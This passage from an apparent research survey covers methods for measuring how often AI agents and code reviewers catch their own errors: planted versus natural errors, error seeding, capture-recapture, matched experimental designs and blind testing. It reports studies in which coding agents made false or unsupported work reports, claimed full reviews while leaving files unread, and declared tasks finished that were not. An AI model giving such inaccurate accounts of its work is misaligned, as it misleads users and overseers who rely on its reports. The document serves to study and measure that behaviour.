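These rates are low partly because Hu and colleagues, like Tsui, collected errors only from failures, which leaves out errors that agents fixed before succeeding. ReInBench also includes errors from successful runs, so a model could have a much lower recovery rate in Hu and colleagues' study than in ReInBench even if it recovered equally well in both.

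Hints helped to show where agents had difficulty. Telling agents that an error existed produced about a third of the improvement that came from also telling them where it was and what kind of error they had made. Dokme and colleagues found much less benefit from hints. They had 12 models continue from 129 natural errors, most of which other models had made. The models corrected 2% of the errors without help, and about 2% when told that there was an error or which action was wrong. When given a repair plan, they corrected 11%. Some of the errors may have been impossible to fix. The researchers had shown that a fix existed for 57 and that none existed for 15, but did not know about the rest.

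Agents sometimes noticed an error without fixing it, or finished the task without fixing it. With a repair plan, one small model acknowledged the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but never corrected it. In another set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the final check had left the error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. Dokme and colleagues therefore counted a recovery as complete only if the agent fixed the error, finished the task and, if there was a user, told them about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its unaided runs.

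### Why these rates cannot be subtracted

The main results show why subtracting a natural-error rate from a planted-error rate doesn't measure the loss in real use.

| Study and result | Errors included | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan, faults with a message | Planted tool faults | The next message treats the result as a problem | 91.3% |
| Kraishan, wrong values | Planted tool faults | The next message treats the result as a problem | 58.8% |
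| Duan and colleagues, desktop tasks | Visible natural errors from all runs | The record shows that the error is gone | 54.8% |
| Bu and colleagues, RoTS-32B | Other agents' errors from failed runs | The first thought recognises the error | 58.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Its own errors from failed runs | The agent completes the task | 23.7% |
| Dokme and colleagues, GPT-6.1-sol | Other models' errors | The agent meets every requirement for recovery | 16% |

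The 54.8% rate is 36.5 points below 91.3% but only 4 points below 58.8%. Neither difference means much as a measure of loss, because the rates count different things. The planted-fault rates include agents that noticed a problem but never solved it, while the natural-error rate includes agents that solved a problem without visibly noticing it. Kraishan's rates also include agents that would have reported a problem even if the result had been correct, and ReInBench has no comparable measure of false alarms. The two rates of 58.8% also describe different errors and models, and judgments made at different moments.

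The measured recovery rate can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) examines tests that compare each action with a fixed reference run. An agent that has received a wrong value may be unable to produce the reference value because it never saw the necessary information. The test then counts this as a failure to recover, even if the agent handles the value it received correctly. The paper recommends giving agents credit for continuing correctly from that value, which can change the measured recovery rate even if their behaviour stays the same.

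Putting natural and planted errors in the same benchmark removes some of these differences, but not all. *ParaRecover* (2026) includes both kinds in tests of agents that use several tools at once, but its harder cases add planted errors to runs that were already faulty. An agent might do worse on those runs because they contain more errors, whether those errors are natural or planted.

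## Counting missed errors in deployed use

In deployed use, an error is counted only if someone notices it. The denominator of the detection rate therefore excludes errors that nobody notices, all of which the model missed.

Suppose a company's model reviewer catches 60 errors in a month, and developers later find 20 that it missed. The detection rate among known errors is 60 out of 80, or 75%. If another 40 errors remain unnoticed, the actual detection rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%. The company can't tell from its records whether those 40 errors exist.

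Other errors are missing from some records because the model fixed them early. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of Claude's work on a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 code-generation events (14%), Claude introduced errors but corrected them before committing the code (saving it to the project's history). A study of that history would omit these corrections and underestimate how well the model catches its own errors. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which records a researcher uses.

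### What users notice

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that developers had chosen to log and publish (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). In one, a developer reported missing database tables. The agent added setup calls and said these ensured the tables existed, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent only then found that its setup routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment.

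The researchers collected 395 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of the 339 they could classify, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. These cases show what kinds of false claims users notice, but not how many they overlook. For example, a false statement that a code check came back "all clean" may not soon cause a visible failure, as a missing table does.

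Large datasets can also miss errors that users don't notice. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not of all sessions. Tang and colleagues identified these reporting errors from developers' objections, so the percentage reflects only the errors that developers noticed.

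### Audits of random samples

Yang and colleagues also sampled 500 sessions at random and checked 435 work reports against the agents' records, a method that can find errors whether or not users complained about them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 42%). The true share in these reports could be higher, because the records were not enough to settle every claim. The share could also differ in private company projects, since all the sessions came from public projects.

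The 37% figure measures how common errors were, but the audit's labels also allowed the researchers to measure detection. They gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were right. A detector built with the same model and guided by the error categories from the user-challenged cases caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were right.

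These are among the few detection rates in this field for natural errors in deployed work. They still aren't real-world rates in the sense used here, because the model was told what kind of error to look for. The answer key also contains only the errors the annotators recognised, and Yang and colleagues warn that the annotators and the detector may make some of the same mistakes.

An audit can also estimate how many errors a reviewer missed. For example, a model might find 120 real errors in some pull requests (proposed code changes) and pass 1,000 others without comment. If experts read a random 100 of those and find one error each in five of them, the model probably missed about 50 errors in total. Its detection rate would be 120 out of 170, or 71%. But with a sample this small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 113, which gives a rate between 52%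 and 88%. This whole range is too high if the experts also overlooked errors, or if the model missed other errors in the pull requests it flagged.

It takes less work to use the comments that human reviewers have already made as the answer key. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) did this for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. AI reviewers raised only about 3% to 4% of the concerns that people had raised. One file referred to a folder that did not exist, and an AI reviewer praised its "correct folder structure". The rate measures only overlap with human reviewers, so it leaves out errors that the people missed, including any that the AI reviewers found.

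### Reports of success on unfinished work

An agent's own report can hide the errors it missed. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files in five tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could count the misses:

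| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read at least part of every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files unread and did not disclose it | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

The agents that reported their review as incomplete missed the most defects, but their users at least knew about the gap. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. These miss rates may not apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require unusually thorough reading.

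Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed to have finished the work. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial work or failure.

AI companies also monitor false claims that models make about their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's safety documents for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. These measures can show how often a model makes such claims, but not what share of its errors it catches.

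### Later bug fixes

If developers later fix a bug in a merged change, that bug got past the original review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found a verified fix within 30 days for 4.5% of merged pull requests from coding agents. This was 1.62 times the rate for human pull requests, which implies a human rate of about 2.8%.

A looser definition gives very different numbers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, counted any bug fix that the same developer proposed in the same repository within seven days of a pull request. The base rate was 45.5%. AI-written pull requests were followed by a fix 5.3 percentage points more often than others, but also by a new feature 4.8 points more often. The developers submitting them therefore seem to have been busier in general, and the study found no clear evidence of extra repair work.

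The lack of a later fix is weak evidence that the code was sound. A bug may surface after the study ends, or remain unnoticed in a feature few people use. Fix counts also depend on how hard people look, so a team that improves its testing may appear to have more bugs.

### Comments that developers accept

Studies of AI code review in production mostly report what happens to the comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 public Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said the problem had been fixed. By this measure, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (70.7%) were useful. They also cite a study by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of model-written comments remained unresolved.

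A resolved discussion doesn't prove that anyone repaired the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem, and cites figures from the manufacturer Beko and from Google that use different outcomes and denominators. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two acceptance rates for one Meta system that writes fixes in response to review comments. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) describes a security reviewer that ran on two production lines for a week.

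*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own use of the code-review product it launched that March. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The tool also caught a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login checks, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

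| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | 70.7% | AI comments that a person resolved or said had been fixed |
| Beko | 73.8% | Automated comments marked as resolved |
| Google | 7.5% | All reviewers' comments that authors addressed by applying an AI-suggested edit |
| Meta, all comments | 10.5% | Accepted fixes as a share of all comments that called for a change |
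| Meta, fixes shown | 21.2% | Accepted fixes as a share of those shown to authors |
| *iCodeReviewer*, first line | 84% (C/C++), 71% (Java) | Accepted review comments |
| Anthropic | Under 1% | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect |

These figures are percentages of comments or suggested fixes, so they leave out every error the reviewer didn't mention and are not real-world detection rates. There appears to be no published detection rate for any AI code reviewer in production. A reviewer that makes 100 comments, 70 of them right, could have a 70% acceptance rate whether the code contained 80 errors or 700. It could raise its acceptance rate by making only its highest-confidence comments, but that would lower its detection rate.

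The companies also have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells its reviewer, typically for $15 to $25 per review, and its announcement gives no miss rate. Its figure of less than 1% measures false alarms only to the extent that engineers assessed the findings, because they may not have marked the ones they ignored. The results for *iCodeReviewer* come from its developers, who do disclose that acceptance remained low on the second production line.

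### Error seeding

Error seeding estimates how many errors reviewers have missed. A team plants errors in its work, measures the share that reviewers catch, and divides the number of natural errors the reviewers found by that share. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 natural ones, the estimated total of natural errors is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, which means they missed an estimated 10.

Mills developed error seeding for software in 1972, according to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010). *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the method's main assumption, that reviewers are equally likely to find planted and natural errors.

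The counts from *RTLReviewBench*, the hardware benchmark, show how far off the estimate can be when this assumption fails. On the same 42 designs, twelve models caught planted bugs in 495 of 504 verdicts (98.2%) and natural bugs in 476 of 504. Seeding would estimate the number of natural bugs as 476 ÷ 0.982, or about 485, which implies that the models missed about 9, when they actually missed 28.

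The two catch rates differ by less than four percentage points, but the estimate of missed bugs is too low by a factor of three. In general,

estimated misses / true misses = odds of catching a natural error / odds of catching a planted error

The hardware reviewers' odds of catching a bug were 476 to 28 (17) for natural bugs and 495 to 9 (55) for planted ones, so seeding would estimate about 0.31 (17/55) of the natural bugs they missed. The error can be much larger for weaker reviewers. If a reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and 50% of natural ones, seeding estimates only one-ninth of the errors that remain. If the planted errors are harder to catch than the natural ones, as they were in OpenAI's experiment, seeding overestimates how many remain.

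False alarms can also distort the estimate. The hardware models rejected about 22% of the correct modules for these designs, so a team that counted every rejection as a natural bug would greatly overestimate the total. Someone has to confirm each reported error before the team uses it in the formula.

Litvak proposes a version of this method for errors in scientific papers, with a separate catch rate for each type. If reviewers catch 10% of one type, Litvak would multiply the number they find by ten. This avoids assuming that all types are equally easy to catch, but it fails for errors like the seven omissions that no system caught, because there are no findings to multiply. Similarly, older evidence from software, cited in the 2010 spreadsheet paper, indicates that seeding has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for those that are hard to find.

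### Two reviewers and the errors neither finds

Capture–recapture needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For software, two reviewers check the same work separately, and the errors they both find correspond to the marked animals caught again.

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer has found 24 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, the 30 it found imply a total of 50:

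N = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so the method estimates that four remain unseen. But if the work contains 20 more errors that neither reviewer can detect, the true total is 70 and 24 remain unseen. The reviewers can't tell from the counts of 40, 30 and 24 whether such errors exist, because the counts are the same either way.

The estimate can fail even when every error is detectable. Suppose two reviewers work independently, and each has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 easy errors and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. Each would find about 50 errors, with 41 in common. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Together they would have found 59 different errors, so the method gives an estimate of two remaining errors when the true number is 41. The estimate is too low because the overlap consists almost entirely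 of easy errors and provides little information about the hard ones.

Researchers have known about this problem since they first applied the method to software inspections. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues introduced it in 1992 and used it on 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of faults. Later experiments by Briand, el Emam and colleagues used four documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. People had made these errors while writing the documents, and the researchers put them back before the inspections. The errors were therefore natural, but they included only those that somebody had already noticed.

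*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of capture-recapture was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates of the number of defects were substantially too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also reports underestimates and proposes a correction based on experience. Briand and colleagues recommend a model that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but it can't be used to estimate how many defects no reviewer could find.

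### Whether models miss the same errors

Running one model twice is a poor substitute for two reviewers. In *RTLReviewBench*, three models each judged the same modules five times, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules. If two runs find exactly the same errors, the capture–recapture estimate of remaining errors is zero, however many both runs missed.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one collection of benchmarks. Agreement was higher for more accurate models and for models from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error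 Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors on numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values.

These studies measured wrong answers, but models could share fewer misses when they review work. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, while rerunning the same model found no more. Using different models therefore helped, but capture–recapture can't count errors like the seven that all of them missed.

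Models can also agree on an error that does not exist. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents agreed that a security flaw existed in the encryption software OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that it did not. Capture–recapture would count such a false alarm as a real error found by both reviewers.

The method can work when the records miss different things. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count agents' actions instead of errors. A separate ledger recorded every action, so the true count was known. The estimate combined activity logs, which lost entries during outages, with the final state of the system, which showed the effects of many of the lost actions. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, though another 23 planned runs were excluded because of data problems. When the estimate used only two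 activity logs that failed in the same outages, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs.

For code review, this suggests pairing a model with a different kind of check, such as running the software, rather than with a second model. But running the software would also need to reveal the errors the model misses about as often as the ones it catches. Theodoro simulated logs in which the loss rate was one fifth higher for actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before.

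## Experimental designs that separate the two rates

Estimates from live records depend on assumptions about errors that nobody has seen. A research group able to verify a lot of work could drop many of those assumptions. It would show one model both its own errors and planted ones, in the same tasks and under the same conditions, and then change the conditions. The model could be, for example, a coding model that handles small requests from a company's developers.

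### Collecting the model's own errors

The group first lets the model do ordinary jobs with its usual tools and instructions, and saves every draft. Engineers who haven't seen the model's report on its work then test the code and read it, even when it passes, because tests cover only some inputs. A second engineer confirms each error, since faulty labels accounted for half of the apparent misses in the first version of *RTLReviewBench*.

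Good models make few errors, so most of the verification time goes to correct work. If 3% of finished jobs contain an error, collecting 300 errors requires verifying 300 / 0.03 = 10,000 jobs. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one engineer. The other 9,700 jobs are useful as correct controls.

Screening the jobs with an inexpensive model first can reduce the work. Suppose the model marks 1,000 of the 10,000 jobs as suspicious. The engineers verify all of those and a random 1,000 of the other 9,000, so each error in the random sample stands for nine. If they find 240 errors in the first group and 7 in the second, the estimated total is 240 + 63 = 303, and they have verified a fifth of the jobs. But the 63 is extrapolated from only seven errors and could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 130. The errors in the unmarked jobs are also the most interesting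 ones, because a model has already missed them.

### Errors in first drafts and finished work

A model removes some errors before it hands over its work. Suppose 10,000 first drafts contain 400 errors, and the model fixes 100 of them unprompted. When someone then asks for a review, it catches 60 of the remaining 300. A study that collects errors only from finished work would report 60 out of 300, or 20%, which is the share of remaining errors that a further review catches. A study that counts from the first drafts would report 160 out of 400, or 40%, which is the share the model catches in total.

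Researchers need to plant errors in first drafts so that the model has the same opportunities to remove planted and natural errors. If they plant errors in finished work, they will be comparing those errors with natural ones that have already survived a check. Some companies hide their models' private reasoning, so researchers may have to start from the first visible draft and miss any earlier corrections.

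### Planting matched errors

To plant an error, the group needs a correct solution to the same job. The model can supply many of these, because it will solve some of the jobs it failed if it tries again. Its correct attempt also has the same style as its faulty one. An engineer has to write the solutions for jobs that the model always fails. The group should keep those jobs but analyse them separately, because they may contain the most misunderstandings.

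Each planted error should match one of the model's own errors in three ways:

- **Type.** If the model's error was a wrong time-zone conversion, the planted error is also a wrong conversion.
- **Position.** The planted error goes into the same function or step, and a user is about as likely to trigger it. To avoid the bias in their fuzzing study, Bundt and colleagues recommend placing planted bugs far from commonly executed code.
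- **Consequence.** The planted error affects about as much of the later code and causes similar failures.

To give an inserted error the same consequence as the error in the model's faulty attempt, researchers often have to rewrite the lines after it so that they agree with the error, as they did in that attempt. The model might then flag the solution because of the rewriting instead of the error. To test for this, researchers can rewrite some correct solutions by a similar amount without changing what they do. If the model flags these more often than untouched solutions, editing alone raises the flag rate.

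### Crossing the four factors

The study varies four factors:

- **Origin:** the model's own error or a matched planted error.
- **Role:** the work appears in the model's earlier turn or in a user's message.
- **Instruction:** the next request asks for a release note, or for a release note and a check of the code.
- **Prevalence:** half of the jobs in a session contain an error, or 3% do.

Crossing the four two-level factors gives 16 combinations. Correct solutions go through the same eight combinations of role, instruction and prevalence, so every detection rate has a matching false-alarm rate. The researchers can show the model each error in every combination because nothing carries over between separate conversations. Human reviewers would recognise an error the second time they saw it.

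In Tsui's test, moving an error also changed whether the model started a new turn. Here, the model always starts a new turn because it is asked for a release note.

Prevalence takes the most resources to vary, because the group has to present long sessions. With three errors in each 100-job session, showing 300 errors takes 100 sessions and 9,700 correct solutions. The first stage already supplied enough correct solutions, but the group may still choose to vary prevalence for only some combinations of the other factors.

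Testing one factor at a time takes fewer conditions, but it can miss effects that depend on two factors together. *RTLReviewBench* tested reviewers giving the reason before or after the verdict, each with and without an instruction to trace the logic of the code. For three models, putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average. The tracing instruction lowered it by about 1 point when the verdict came first. Making both changes raised accuracy by about 7 points more than the sum of their separate effects (95% interval 3.5 to 9.6).

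### Scoring the replies

The group scores four things separately: whether the model reported the error, whether it corrected it, whether it reported errors in correct work, and whether its stated reason identified the real fault. A single verdict can hide these differences. In *RTLReviewBench*, Gemma 4 called one circuit "correct", then explained why the code was buggy. In 15 replies, a model's explanation contradicted its verdict in this way.

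Any models that judge the replies shouldn't know which condition a reply came from, and they should come from more than one company. Both main judges in that benchmark rated explanations from their own company's models more favourably, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A judge can also be more accurate in one condition than in another. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a judge's scores may stop tracking quality when the replies change in style or length, even if the prompts stay the same. Asking a model to check will probably produce longer, more explicit replies. Human raters should therefore score a sample from every combination, not just a sample from the whole study.

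### What each comparison can show

| Explanation of the gap | Comparison that isolates it | Result that would count against it | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors are of easier types | Unmatched planted errors and planted errors matched on type | Equal detection | Errors of one type can still differ |
| Models miss errors they make themselves | Own errors and fully matched planted errors in the same jobs | Equal detection | The surrounding code differs |
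| The surrounding work makes an own error look right | The same wrong line in its original solution and in a correct one | Equal detection | The line may clash with the new code's style |
| Models are lenient towards their own text | The same error in the model's turn and in a user's message | Equal detection | A moved error loses some of its context |
| Tests ask for a check | The same conversation with and without the request | No rise in detection | The request may change what the model reports, not what it notices |
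| Errors are rarer in real work | The same errors in sessions with 50% and 3% faulty jobs | No change in threshold | The sessions contain different earlier work |
| Own errors have already survived a check | Own errors from first drafts and from finished work | Equal detection | Finished work differs in other ways too |
| The model recognises a test | The same planted errors in the laboratory and in live work | Equal detection | Live jobs have other tools and histories |

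A non-significant difference isn't enough to call two rates equal, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The group should decide in advance the largest difference it will ignore, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. If the limit is 5 points, a 95% interval from −3 to +4 counts against an explanation that predicts a larger difference, while an interval from −9 to +11 leaves the question open.

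The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model, so the true difference is zero. The group could do the same by showing the model some errors twice under identical conditions. Any difference between the two results would come from noise or a fault in the scoring.

### When an own error changes place

Moving a model's own error into a user's message keeps the error's wording but changes its context. When the model wrote the line, it had the original request, the files it had opened, the results of its commands and perhaps its private reasoning. The user's message may contain only the request and the code. A language model's reply depends on all the text before it, so removing some of that text can change whether the model notices the error. The error may be easier to notice without the reasoning that led to it, but harder to notice without a file that contradicts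 the code.

The group can separate the two effects by testing the error in three conditions: the original conversation, a shortened conversation where the code is still in the model's turn, and a user's message with the same shortened context. If the detection rates are 30%, 38% and 55%, shortening the context accounts for 8 of the 25 points and moving the code to a user's message accounts for 17. The private reasoning may be impossible to restore, so the first condition has to continue the conversation in which the model made the error.

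### How many errors the study needs

The main comparison uses pairs, each with one own error and its planted match. Let *u* be the share of pairs in which the model catches only the planted error, and *v* the share in which it catches only its own. The difference between the detection rates is *δ* = *u* − *v*. With one reply per error, the sample-size formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, becomes

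*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*u* + *v* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size *δ*.

Suppose the model catches 70% of planted errors and 60% of its own, with *u* = 20% and *v* = 10%. The study then needs 7.85 × 0.29 / 0.01, or about 228 pairs. Without pairing, it would need about 353 errors of each kind. Pairing reduces the number needed because both errors are easy to catch in some jobs and hard to catch in others, and this variation cancels out within a pair.

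With 300 pairs, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 9 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same *u* + *v* would take about 934 pairs and more than 31,000 verified jobs.

Asking the model for several replies to each error takes much less work than finding new errors. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain would be smaller for models that nearly always repeat their verdict, as the hardware reviewers did.

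### Errors that are not independent

Errors from the same job share a request, a codebase and perhaps a misunderstanding, so they need the same kind of correction as the hardware reviewers' verdicts. If each job supplies *m* pairs whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of pairs has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

For three pairs per job and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6. The 300 pairs then provide about as much information as 188 independent pairs, and the smallest detectable difference rises from 9 to 11 points. The effect can be much larger. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. As with the hardware designs, the group should resample whole jobs to calculate confidence intervals.

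Results also cluster by model. Each model makes its own errors, so a study of five models needs five collections, or about 50,000 verified jobs. Suppose the five models' catch rates differ between planted errors and their own errors by 4, 6, 9, 12 and 14 points. The average gap is 9, but with only five models, the 95% interval for the average across models in general runs from about 4 to 14. Adding jobs would make each model's figure more precise but wouldn't show how a sixth model would behave.

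Sixteen combinations also allow 120 pairwise comparisons, and about six of those would look significant by chance if nothing had any effect. The group should name its main comparison in advance and correct the others for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies this correction to every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report.

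### Reweighting planted errors

If a study already has planted errors of several types, the group can adjust the result to the natural mix without planting more. Each planted error gets the weight

weight = share of its type among natural errors / share of its type among planted errors

In the earlier example of slips and misconceptions, each slip gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and each misconception gets 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. These weights lower the detection rate from 78% to 48%. This removes the part of the gap caused by the different mix of errors, but not the part caused by different conditions.

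Large weights also make the result less precise. Of the 300 planted errors, 60 are misconceptions that now account for 70% of the total weight. The effective sample size is therefore about 117, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares.

Medical researchers use similar weights to apply trial results to a different group of patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) explains that reweighting can't recover kinds of case that are missing from the sample. For example, if nobody planted an omission, reweighting can't estimate how often the model would catch one. The natural mix of errors must also come from an audit, not from a list of errors that users happened to notice.

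A more serious problem arises when the chance of catching an error differs between planted and natural errors of the same type, which reweighting can't correct. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) describes the medical equivalent, in which similar patients respond differently because standard care has changed. The multiplication experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests this can happen with language models, since the planted errors covered nearly all of the natural ones and the gap remained.

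More elaborate methods combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing results. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies this approach to ratings of AI output. The estimate can still be right if either the weights or the predictions are wrong, but not if both are. It is most likely to work in a narrow job, such as processing one company's invoices. In open-ended conversation, what the user types next depends on the model's last reply. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a benchmark average may then not be defensible as a guarantee.

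### From the laboratory to live work

Even a careful laboratory study may look like a test. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025), a simple classifier classed only 14.8% of the original test prompts as resembling real use. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic raised this to 26.4%, while random rewriting raised it only to 15.1%. To find out whether the setting changes error detection, researchers have to plant some of the same errors in live work without telling the model or its users which jobs contain them.

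Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) made this comparison with doctors in *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*. People trained to describe the symptoms of tuberculosis visited clinics and hospitals, posing as ordinary patients. In 111 of 274 visits (41%), the doctor took at least one appropriate step, such as ordering a chest X-ray. When the doctors later took a declared test on the same case, the rate was 45 percentage points higher. Lack of knowledge can't explain that difference. The result shows how much a declared test can overstate everyday performance, though it doesn't predict the size of the gap for a language model.

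The doctors had agreed to a visit "at some point in the next six months", so they had consented without knowing exactly when it would happen. Developers could agree to planted errors in the same way. The researchers also sent only one such patient to each village clinic, because doctors would have been more likely to recognise these patients after further visits.

A forensic laboratory in Houston safely ran blind tests of its analysts over several years. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that a separate quality team submitted 973 mock cases between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised 51 as tests. The team kept invented fingerprint records out of state and federal databases. For code, a separate team could plant errors only in changes that can't reach customers until it has removed the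 errors, and could exclude payments, security and medical systems.

The team also needs a reliable record of what it planted. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) had to exclude 12 of 570 conclusions from the laboratory's firearms tests, reported in *Blind testing in firearms*, because nobody could tell which gun had fired the bullets. The invisible ink meant to identify the bullets had rubbed off or had never been applied.

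Planted cases in live work can still be easier or harder than natural ones. The Houston laboratory made its firearms cases deliberately difficult, so the results don't describe routine work. In airport screening, planted cases can be too easy. Many airports insert images of weapons and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage and count how many the screeners find. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) studied an airport where screeners found 88% of these images but judged 34% unrealistic. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it was inside a bag. The researchers think the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners detect real threats, although it can still show which screeners perform better.

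Planting errors also makes them more common. The Houston firearms section aims for mock cases equal to about 5% of its monthly output. If 3% of coding jobs already contain an error, planting errors in another 5% would raise the total to about 8%. Airports raise the frequency to keep screeners alert. A study of ordinary conditions should plant far fewer errors, perhaps one in 200 jobs, which gives only 50 planted errors in 10,000 jobs.

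Alongside the planting, engineers audit a random sample of jobs for natural errors. If 4% of first drafts contain an error, an audit of 1,000 jobs finds about 40. If the model caught 20 of them, its detection rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 66%. The group can then take these natural errors back to the laboratory, which completes a comparison such as this invented one:

| | Laboratory | Live work |
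|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 85% | 75% |
| Natural errors | 70% | 50% |

In this example, moving to live work lowers detection by 10 percentage points for planted errors and 20 for natural ones. A company that only planted errors would measure the 75% detection rate for planted errors but not the 50% rate for natural ones. If it used the 75% in error seeding to estimate how many natural errors its model had missed, its estimate would be only a third of the true number.
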